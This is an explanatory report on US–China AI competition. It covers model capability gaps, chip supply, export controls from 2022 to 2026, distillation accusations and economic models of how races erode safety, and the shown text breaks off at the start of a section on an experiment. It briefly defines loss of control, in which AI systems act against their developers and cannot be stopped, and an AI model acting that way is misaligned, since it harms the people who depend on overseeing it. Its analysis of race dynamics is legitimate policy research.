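# US–China competition and AI risk: is a field led by the West safer than one China contests?

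## What are the United States and China competing for in AI, and how close are they?

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, to put them to use, and to have other countries adopt their technology. Economic growth and military power both depend on the outcome, and each government treats the other's progress as a danger. The competition also matters for AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI, because companies or states that fear losing may skip precautions. One harm that worries researchers is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. Whether the world is safer with American developers far ahead or with Chinese developers close behind depends partly on how large the gap is now, and different measures of that gap give very different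 answers.

### Developers, models and terms

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their main Chinese counterparts are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai (GLM). ByteDance and Tencent are large too, mostly through consumer apps. All of these companies build general-purpose models, which are programs that write text and code, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models.

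To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the output improves. Training the model and serving it to customers both take compute, meaning chips and the time for which they run. The developer can then keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as the American companies mostly do, or publish them as "open weights" so that anyone can run and alter the model. Chinese developers have specialised in open weights, although Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) reports that they now tend to keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic competes with these developers and wants Washington to restrict them further, which is a reason to treat the figures it chooses to cite with care.

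Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer asks the stronger model many questions and trains the weaker one on the answers, so that it gains some of the stronger model's skill without the developer having to repeat the original research.

### Why chips are the bottleneck

China is not short of the electricity, researchers and data that AI development also needs, but its advantages in them are smaller than they look. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a scholar at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and cheap power cannot replace advanced chips. Qian also reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions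 in 2025, and that developers in both countries do their basic training largely on the same, mostly Western internet.

The chips come from a supply chain that American and allied companies control. Nvidia designs the leading AI processors in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that the finest circuits require. China cannot buy these machines, and its factories cannot yet mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

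Huawei, the electronics company, is the main domestic alternative. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware, 27 November 2026) compares Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200. At low precision, the Huawei chip performs 2 quadrillion calculations a second, against 50 quadrillion for the Nvidia chip when it runs a finished model. The Huawei chip also has half as much memory and fetches data from it at about a fifth of the speed. Huawei makes far fewer chips, too. An analysis of the two companies' roadmaps, cited by Anthropic, projects that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

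Those percentages compare the output of two firms and don't measure how much compute each country can use. They leave out the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, which would widen the gap, and the Nvidia chips Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in, which would narrow it. Anthropic also quotes a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington first tightened its restrictions.

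The disparity also appears in individual models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which it released in November 2025. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶, about 120 times as many, to train Grok 4, released that July, though it labels this figure speculative. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch's general index of capability, close to the 147 scored by Grok 4, which came out four months earlier.

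### The gap between the models

Epoch's index combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, into one scale. The lag is the number of months between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese model reaching it. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The average is based on scores through December 2025.

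Epoch's 2026 comparison is between open-weight and closed models, and it stands in for a comparison of countries only because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In May, Epoch found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January; an earlier edition had put the lag at three. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4. Epoch's margins of error for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap, so the four-month lag is a rough estimate.

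The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the leading American systems. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the estimate in July, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared to have made it out of date. Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where users vote between pairs of answers, and cost 40% less. The headline overstated this evidence, because Opus 4.8 had stopped being Anthropic's flagship in June and users' preferences are a weak guide to performance on hard technical work.

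Several estimates cover only cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated the gap on these tasks at four to seven months. A 16 October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on such tasks, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Tom's Hardware later reported this as a gap "in intelligence", which is broader than what Epoch measured.

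Gaps given as percentages are easier to misread than gaps given in months. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation from early October that the top Chinese model was only 3% behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. By late November, on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) had 47 points and the best American one (Claude Fable 5.2) had 65, a gap of 28%. New American releases explain some of the difference between the two percentages, and Artificial Analysis had just added tests on which Chinese models do poorly. But the percentages differ mostly because they come from different tests. If the leading models all get similar scores on a test, the gap will look small however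 much their underlying abilities differ.

Public tests may also overstate how capable Chinese models are. *GLM-5.3*, an issue of the AI newsletter Interconnects, points out that scores on well-known indices directly move Zhipu's share price, which gives the company more reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to optimise for them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests can underrate Chinese models, because testers often run them through third-party hosts to keep the questions secret, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look weaker than it is. Comparisons of publicly available models also miss systems that American companies have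 not released widely, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026.

The US lead over China in general AI capability is roughly four to eight months for most of 2026, and probably six to eight. The nine-month lead that Tom's Hardware mentions is a forecast that assumes American companies succeed in stopping distillation.

China trails the United States by only months in AI models but by perhaps tenfold or more in chips. Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, attributes the small gap in models to China's deepening expertise and skill at fitting models to domestic hardware. Anthropic acknowledges the talent but attributes the small gap to leaks of American compute and model outputs to Chinese developers. These explanations could both be true, and no published figure shows how much each contributes.

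### Export controls, 2022 to 2026

Export controls are US and allied rules that restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the US rules, introduced the first broad set on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced processors, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS says the aim is to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

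The later rules mostly closed loopholes in the earlier ones. The first controls restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchange data with one another, so powerful chips with slower links could still be exported. In October 2023 BIS switched to performance density, roughly processing power per unit of chip area, and extended licensing to 43 countries to cover goods reaching China through middlemen, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

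The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which rationed chips worldwide. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes three tiers: close allies with almost free access, China and other arms-embargoed states with none, and dozens of countries in between with national caps. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American regulations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

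All these rules treated chips as goods, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could apparently still rent time on one. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips because data centres there could sell computing services to China. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to stop the practice, but the Senate had not done so by May.

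BIS then issued a regulation, dated 16 November 2026 and in force from 19 November, that applies to data centres anywhere in the world (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The licence requirement can also apply to chips already installed, if the operator starts using them for such customers.

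The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their peak speed, a plausible rate for training, those chips would need more than five months to do the computation that Epoch attributes to Kimi K2 Thinking. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips to run experiments or serve customers on a modest scale, but they would need a licence to train frontier models.

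According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. BIS maintains that renting to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023, although some companies had built a business on it.

American firms may still sell China less advanced chips, and President Trump seemed keen to preserve that distinction when he met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Reuters has reported that Zhipu postponed releases because it lacked chips. But the Chinese models on sale in late November were already finished when the rule took effect, so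 their scores don't show how it affected capability. Evidence that such controls slow China down would not by itself show that they make AI safer.

### The accusations of distillation

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. American AI companies complain that Chinese developers distil other companies' models without permission. Anthropic describes networks of thousands of fraudulent accounts that get round its restrictions and systematically collect answers, which it calls industrial espionage. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also condemned the practice. By May 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had issued a memo on it, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill.

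Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. Anthropic replies that people inside the Chinese industry admit it, including a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut that spares companies from building their own training data. The companies making the accusation lose business to cheap Chinese models, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records on which they base it. The law is also unsettled, given that Anthropic asks Congress to clarify that such distillation is illegal. American companies have since strengthened their defences against distillation, which may provide a better test. If Chinese progress slows markedly while access to chips stays the same, distillation mattered a great deal.

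### Is it a race?

American executives and politicians often call the competition a race, and OpenAI has said that the United States "can and must win" it. The word "race" implies two disputed claims: that both countries are pursuing the same goal, and that the first to reach it gains an advantage the other cannot overcome.

People who see the competition as a race usually treat superintelligence as the finish line. This is AI far more capable than people at almost every task, and it might improve itself so fast that nobody could catch up. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Bill Drexel (2026) of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, calls the hope of winning this way "breakaway dominance" and thinks it misplaced. He argues that neither side is likely to hold a large enough lead for long enough, because Chinese developers follow within months, and he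 notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. He wants Washington to pay more attention to two slower contests, over whose values other countries adopt along with their AI systems and over who writes the international rules. His argument is weakest if self-improving AI does arrive, since a six-month lead could then matter more than ever, and he concedes that some predictions of such a takeoff fit the winner-takes-all picture. Anthropic wants a longer American lead, but it also warns that "race" suggests a finish line that does not exist.

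It is harder to establish whether Beijing is pursuing superintelligence. Its AI+ initiative aims to spread AI through the economy and the state, with an emphasis on "embodied intelligence", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. A government with that aim would care more about putting cheap, adequate models in every factory and ministry than about having the single best one. Anthropic argues, however, that the Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, and it points to tens of billions of dollars of state money for AI and chips. That spending is consistent with either aim, because a country that wants AI everywhere needs its own chips as much as one that wants superintelligence. Chinese companies are clearly trying to match the best American models, but the public evidence suggests that the state's priorities are wide adoption and independence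 from American suppliers. That evidence does not rule out a secret superintelligence programme, but a crash effort on the American scale would need chips that China cannot yet make or freely buy.

Official statements do little to settle what the two countries are competing for. According to the Chinese account of the Xi–Trump summit in September 2026, the leaders agreed that their countries should draw on their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a guest essay by Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, includes this account. Paraná argues that talk of a race can bring one about, because if each side assumes that restraint would only let the other move ahead, acceleration looks rational to both. China has an obvious interest in this argument because American restrictions hurt it. American policy documents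 describe a contest in two parts, in which the export controls target China's military and the administration's AI Action Plan aims to sell American chips and models to everyone else.

The distribution of power in the field matters more for safety than the dispute over the word. In a Western-dominated field, American developers and the allied firms that supply them have a lead so large that no one else can match or check their AI. "Western" means American in practice, since in mid-2025 the French company Mistral's Medium 3 scored 135 on Epoch's index, compared with 147 for OpenAI's o3. In a Chinese-challenged field, American developers lead but Chinese ones can match a new capability within months, so customers and governments elsewhere have a real alternative. A multipolar field has several independent centres of power, none of them dominant. Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 suggest a scale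 for these leads, with 12 to 24 months in the scenario it hopes for and a few months in the one it fears. At the end of 2026, the field is Chinese-challenged in models but much closer to Western-dominated in chips.

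## Why might two rivals build AI less safely than one developer would?

A developer with no rivals can take as long as it likes over safety. If it has a rival, time spent on precautions may let the rival finish first, and a developer that dreads losing may accept some risk of disaster to avoid it. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of such races. The models use invented units, so they cannot be used to measure how dangerous the rivalry between the United States and China is, but they can show which features of a race push developers towards risk. Some of the results are unexpected. For example, a longer lead can come with less safety, and a greater shared danger can slow every developer down.

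### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

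Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much worse a team considers a rival's win than its own. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe, successful AI as bad as a disaster.

The paper then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. A team without rivals would choose complete safety, because it wins whatever it does. Teams with rivals often choose less safety, and they can reach that point gradually as each reduces its precautions a little in response to the others.

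### How much caution can a leader afford?

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the gap between them D, and suppose the leader chooses safety level s. To finish first, the laggard has to make up the gap by setting its own safety just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, and that is what winning is worth to it. If the laggard stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the laggard values that outcome at 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). Cutting precautions pays for the laggard when

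s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result without the derivation. If the laggard cuts more precautions than it needs to, the leader has to cut more of its own.

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4. The leader's safety level is then 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The laggard could win with a safety level of 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because staying behind is also worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. If the gap doubles to 0.4 and enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. Safety falls despite the larger lead because enmity grew 2.5 times while the gap only doubled.

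In this formula, enmity means the laggard's hostility toward the leader. If the United States leads, the risk China would run to prevent an American victory depends on how bad China thinks that victory would be. A policy that lengthens the American lead but makes China more hostile, as export controls conceivably could, might therefore leave American developers less room for caution. The formula does not show whether any actual policy has had this effect.

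The value of a lead also depends on its size relative to the time a developer could save by dropping precautions. If dropping them all saved a year, a six-month lead would correspond to D = 0.5, and the leader could be completely safe only if enmity were 0.5 or less. If it saved two months, the same lead would allow complete safety at any level of enmity up to 1. The model takes this trade-off between safety and speed as given.

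### More competitors and better information

To compare whole races, the paper averages over all the capabilities that teams might be randomly assigned. The table uses the paper's formulas to give the probability of disaster when a team's capability can be anything from 0 to 1.5. On this scale, 1 is the amount a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
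|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 25% | 40% | 70% |
| Only its own | 33% | 50% | 58% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 30% | 52% | 54% | 75% |

In the model, higher enmity makes every race more dangerous. Adding teams does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case, only the weak teams take fewer precautions, and having more teams makes it unlikely that a weak one wins. With capabilities ranging up to 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

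In this model, information about capabilities increases the danger. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, has to choose one safety level for all circumstances, while a team that sees a rival just behind it cuts precautions to stay ahead. The 2013 paper described the first case as close to reality, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now watch one another's test scores month by month, so the bottom row of the table is probably the better description, though still not a close fit. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way governments count planes or missiles, and that assessments of them are often wrong. A leader that underestimates its lead will give up more safety than it needs to.

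Emery-Xu, Park and Trager returned to the problem of information in a 2024 article on races between states with unequal capabilities. In *Information Hazards in AI Races*, apparently an earlier version of the article, states divide their resources between performance, which raises the chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. When capabilities are unequal, news about a rival can make a state either more or less cautious. By the formula D/e, a leader has room for more caution if it learns that its rival is far behind, and less if it learns that its rival is close.

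*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models the effect of the number of competitors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as people do. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. If there are fewer firms than a critical number, they can expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above that number, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, presumably because a firm that drops out still faces the danger that the others create. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes a disaster more or less likely once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.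 Restricting developers' resources could therefore reduce that risk in one market and increase it in another.

### When the laggard is the danger

In the two-team case above, the laggard never wins, but its threat to overtake makes the leader less careful, and any disaster comes from the leader's AI. The draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states in which the laggard can cause the disaster itself. Each state's knowledge of a technology, such as an AI weapon, starts low and may rise over time to the highest of three levels. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level can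 deploy the technology without risk, which gives both states a reason to wait.

Whether a close race is safer than a lopsided one depends on how hostile the laggard is and how well its inferior technology works. A laggard will wait to deploy if it is only mildly hostile, or if it is so far behind that even a reckless deployment would probably fail. In both situations, the risk rises if the laggard catches up. A very hostile laggard whose technology gives it a real chance of success will risk deploying before it is ready. In that situation, catching up lowers the risk, because the laggard can then get the same performance from a version it understands.

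Under certain conditions, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying the laggard's technology ends the contest. If this product is no more than twice the disaster risk of a cautious deployment, both states wait until the technology is safe. Above that level, a tie is more dangerous than a gap between the states, until the product passes a second threshold and the gap becomes more dangerous.

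Under the formula D/e, by contrast, a longer lead always helps if enmity stays the same. In both models, higher enmity never makes a race safer. They differ on the lead because Stafford and colleagues let the laggard act on its desperation. In their model, the safest lead may be one so long that the laggard gives up, and a shorter one may be worse than no lead. Chinese developers, whose models trail by months, look more like a laggard that can still compete than one that would give up. Stafford and colleagues warn against using this result to justify engineering gaps between great powers, and they think reducing enmity through institutions that build trust may work better.

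### Why shared danger can produce restraint

A common argument for racing treats the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, rejects this argument. They think racing is against a country's own interest once it counts the dangers and the likelihood of provoking its opponent to race.

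A model published in September 2026 shows when each view is right. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would pace without a government forcing them. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for it shortly before the model was published.

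Each firm chooses a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard, or rate at which disasters arrive, generally grows with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's advances.

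When two firms are level with each other and exactly on the threshold, they advance at speed g without risk if both pace, and at speed 1 if both race. Each firm's profits rise with their shared speed at a rate of α − β, because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's profit growth. The danger of racing can be expressed as a single constant rate, called the effective hazard. If it is less than (1 − g)(α − β), both firms do better by racing, and an agreement to pace would not last.

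The leading firm may instead expect its rival to race regardless. Racing then gives the leader (1 − g)α in extra growth, which is more than in the other case, so the danger has to be greater before the leader will slow down alone. The two danger cutoffs divide all possible races into three regions.

| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
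| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

In the middle region, each firm will pace if it expects the other to pace and race if it expects the other to race, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. One of the paper's examples sets the effective hazard at 0.9. If the leader slows to the safe speed until its rival catches up and both then race, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. If both pace instead, the slowdown leads to permanent safety.

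Restraint requires the leader to wait while the firm behind, which always races, draws level. In a race between countries, American developers would have to let Chinese ones catch up. The firms also have to start pacing themselves early enough. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, a leader that waited would lose too much growth and stay exposed to danger for too long, so it keeps racing, even though pacing would have been stable had the firms started sooner.

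*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the prospect of even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody, because the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player decides when to deploy. The paper also cites Growiec and Prettner, who find that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing that risk.

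The disagreement seems to be about whether one side's restraint reduces the danger. If a rival will release an equally dangerous system anyway, holding back doesn't make anyone safer, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable system in existence, so a leader that slows down makes the world safer for as long as it stays ahead. This describes a race with a clear leader better than one in which several developers are level. Impatience works against restraint in both papers, since Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms that discount the future more heavily are harder to hold to a slower pace.

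### Secrecy makes restraint harder

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not see their latest work for some time. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between development and release. During the lag, a firm that has promised to pace itself can race without anyone noticing. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that the rival can never close, because both are now moving at full speed.

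Pacing is unstable with any lag when the danger is low, and stable with any lag when the danger is high enough. In between, firms can tolerate a lag up to some limit, which rises with the danger. With the table's values of α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that is constant above the threshold, the paper's formula gives a limit about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. The authors conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by admitting outside evaluators.

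This result differs from that of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which information makes races more dangerous, because the two papers model different uses of information. In the 2013 model, teams choose their precautions once, so they can use news about a rival only to adjust how much risk they take. In the 2026 model, firms choose again at every moment and can punish a broken promise if they can see it. Openness about capabilities should therefore help two countries that have already agreed to restrain themselves, but it may do harm if they have no such agreement.

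### What does one developer's restraint achieve?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts numbers on these incentives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). He models three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, they compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning it.

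The companies go faster than they would under a common rule that set the same research share for everyone, because they share the hazard and compete for a prize. Each company creates a third of the danger, so when it slows down it counts only the benefit of reducing that third. It may also lose the prize to a rival if it waits. Suppose that, under the common rule, another month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative risk by one small unit. A racing company would need a reduction of 33 units to accept the same delay. The shared hazard accounts for two of the 32 extra units and the prize for the other 30.

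The racing companies use 50% of their compute for capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would use 0.06% for that research, finish in 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe. A milder rule that delayed them by at most a year would still leave the chance at 47%.

Only the results for the common rules are findings. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the pull of the prize so that the companies choose to spend 50%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Averaged over the order in which the two forces are removed, the prize then accounts for 44% of the difference between racing and the rule, down from 65% in the main case. If takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, 50% cannot be a stable choice, however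 strong the pull of the prize. The numbers are best read as an illustration of how large the gap between racing and coordination could be.

If only one company adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the rule. Unilateral restraint helps here because the company that slows down adds less danger and its rivals also slow down a little. Fudenberg and Koh are more pessimistic about a leader that slows down while its rival races, except when the danger is very high.

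The chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four. Gan gives each newcomer its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among more firms. The risk rises under both assumptions, which makes the result more convincing, although Gan shows it only for particular numerical cases and not as a general theorem.

Full openness would remove both forces. If every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each would face the full effect of the danger it added. All three would then slow to the coordinated pace. Chinese developers' open weights fall far short of full openness. Developers release the models some time after training them and can keep the research behind them private, which restores part of the advantage of moving fast. Gan also leaves out what happens when published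 findings reach foreign competitors.

### Does better safety research help?

Progress in safety makes a race less dangerous in some models but not in others. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, with enmity at 0.3, two states deploy their most powerful technology at every stage if its disaster risk is below about 17% per attempt. Above about 20%, neither deploys its most powerful technology, and the laggard deploys nothing until it catches up. Research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would start using technology they had considered too dangerous. Further progress would eventually lower the overall chance again.

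Gan finds a weaker version of the same effect. When all the companies must raise their spending on safety from 5% to 25% of compute, they also raise their spending on capability from 50% to 75%, using compute that would have served customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but the same safety spending under a common rule would cut it to 4%. If safety research becomes more productive instead, the companies lose between a quarter and a third of the benefit by racing faster.

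In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress encourages restraint because firms can develop faster without any risk, so they give up less by pacing. This lowers both cutoffs in the table. If the safety threshold rises at 0.9 instead of 0.5, they become 0.1 and 0.2, and a much smaller danger is enough to make pacing stable. However fast safety progresses, though, racing can remain stable too.

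The effect of safety research depends on what it produces. A method that makes a reckless system slightly less likely to fail may tempt developers to deploy it. But if research shows developers how to move quickly without endangering anyone, they lose less speed by being careful. The same project may do both, which is a reason to expect safety research to help less than its technical results suggest, but only a weak reason to fear that it does net harm.

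### From companies to countries

Most of these models describe companies, but Stafford and colleagues have states in mind, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. RAND, an American research organisation, also models a race between countries, which weigh the advantage of moving first against dangers such as uncontrolled AI and war between great powers. Its results suggest that the countries' incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

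In some ways, countries have more reason for restraint than companies do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their profits in a disaster, whereas a government would also have to consider its citizens' lives. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took account of losses to society. A model of companies therefore probably overstates how reckless countries are in this respect, provided that their governments believe in the danger.

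Enmity between the rivals increases the danger. A company that loses a market can buy the winner's product or move into another business, but a government may fear that a rival with much better AI could dictate terms to it for decades. *Safety Not Guaranteed* assumes that each side would rather lose than suffer a shared disaster, and *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that losing is at worst as bad as one. If either government thought losing was worse than a disaster, the race would be more dangerous than either model describes.

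The danger also depends heavily on the size of the prize, which is the assumption most open to doubt. Developers have little reason to cut corners if arriving first brings no lasting advantage. In Gan's model, halving the pull of the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, with the same technology and number of companies. A country that mainly wants cheap AI throughout its economy has less to lose from coming second than one that expects the winner to rule the world. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they worry that an American sprint could change that. In the first model's terms, such a sprint would increase China's enmity and reduce the caution that the American lead allows.

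Countries also lack the remedy that works best in Gan's model, a rule that binds everyone. A government can impose such a rule on the companies in its territory, but no authority can impose one on both the US and China. The two countries would have to rely on mutual threats, like those that sustain pacing between the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and each would need to be able to check what the other is doing.

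The models that treat each country as a single player leave out the competition inside it. Gan's three racing companies are all in one country, and they face a 75% chance of catastrophe without any foreign competitor. If Chinese developers dropped out, the leading American ones would still compete with one another. China's presence adds competitors that the American government could not regulate alone, and there is probably more enmity between the two sides than among the American companies.

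## Is there evidence that rivalry with China makes developers less careful?

The race models assume that a close rival tempts a developer to drop precautions, but whether real developers do so is an empirical question. Experiments and companies' own safety policies give some support to the claim that competition makes developers less careful. There is much less evidence that competition with China in particular has this effect, partly because the leading American developers have closer rivals at home. No one appears to have measured the size of either effect.

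### A race played for money

Experiments on contests have found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews that work and adds an experiment designed to resemble an AI race. Between June 2024 and July 2025, the researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

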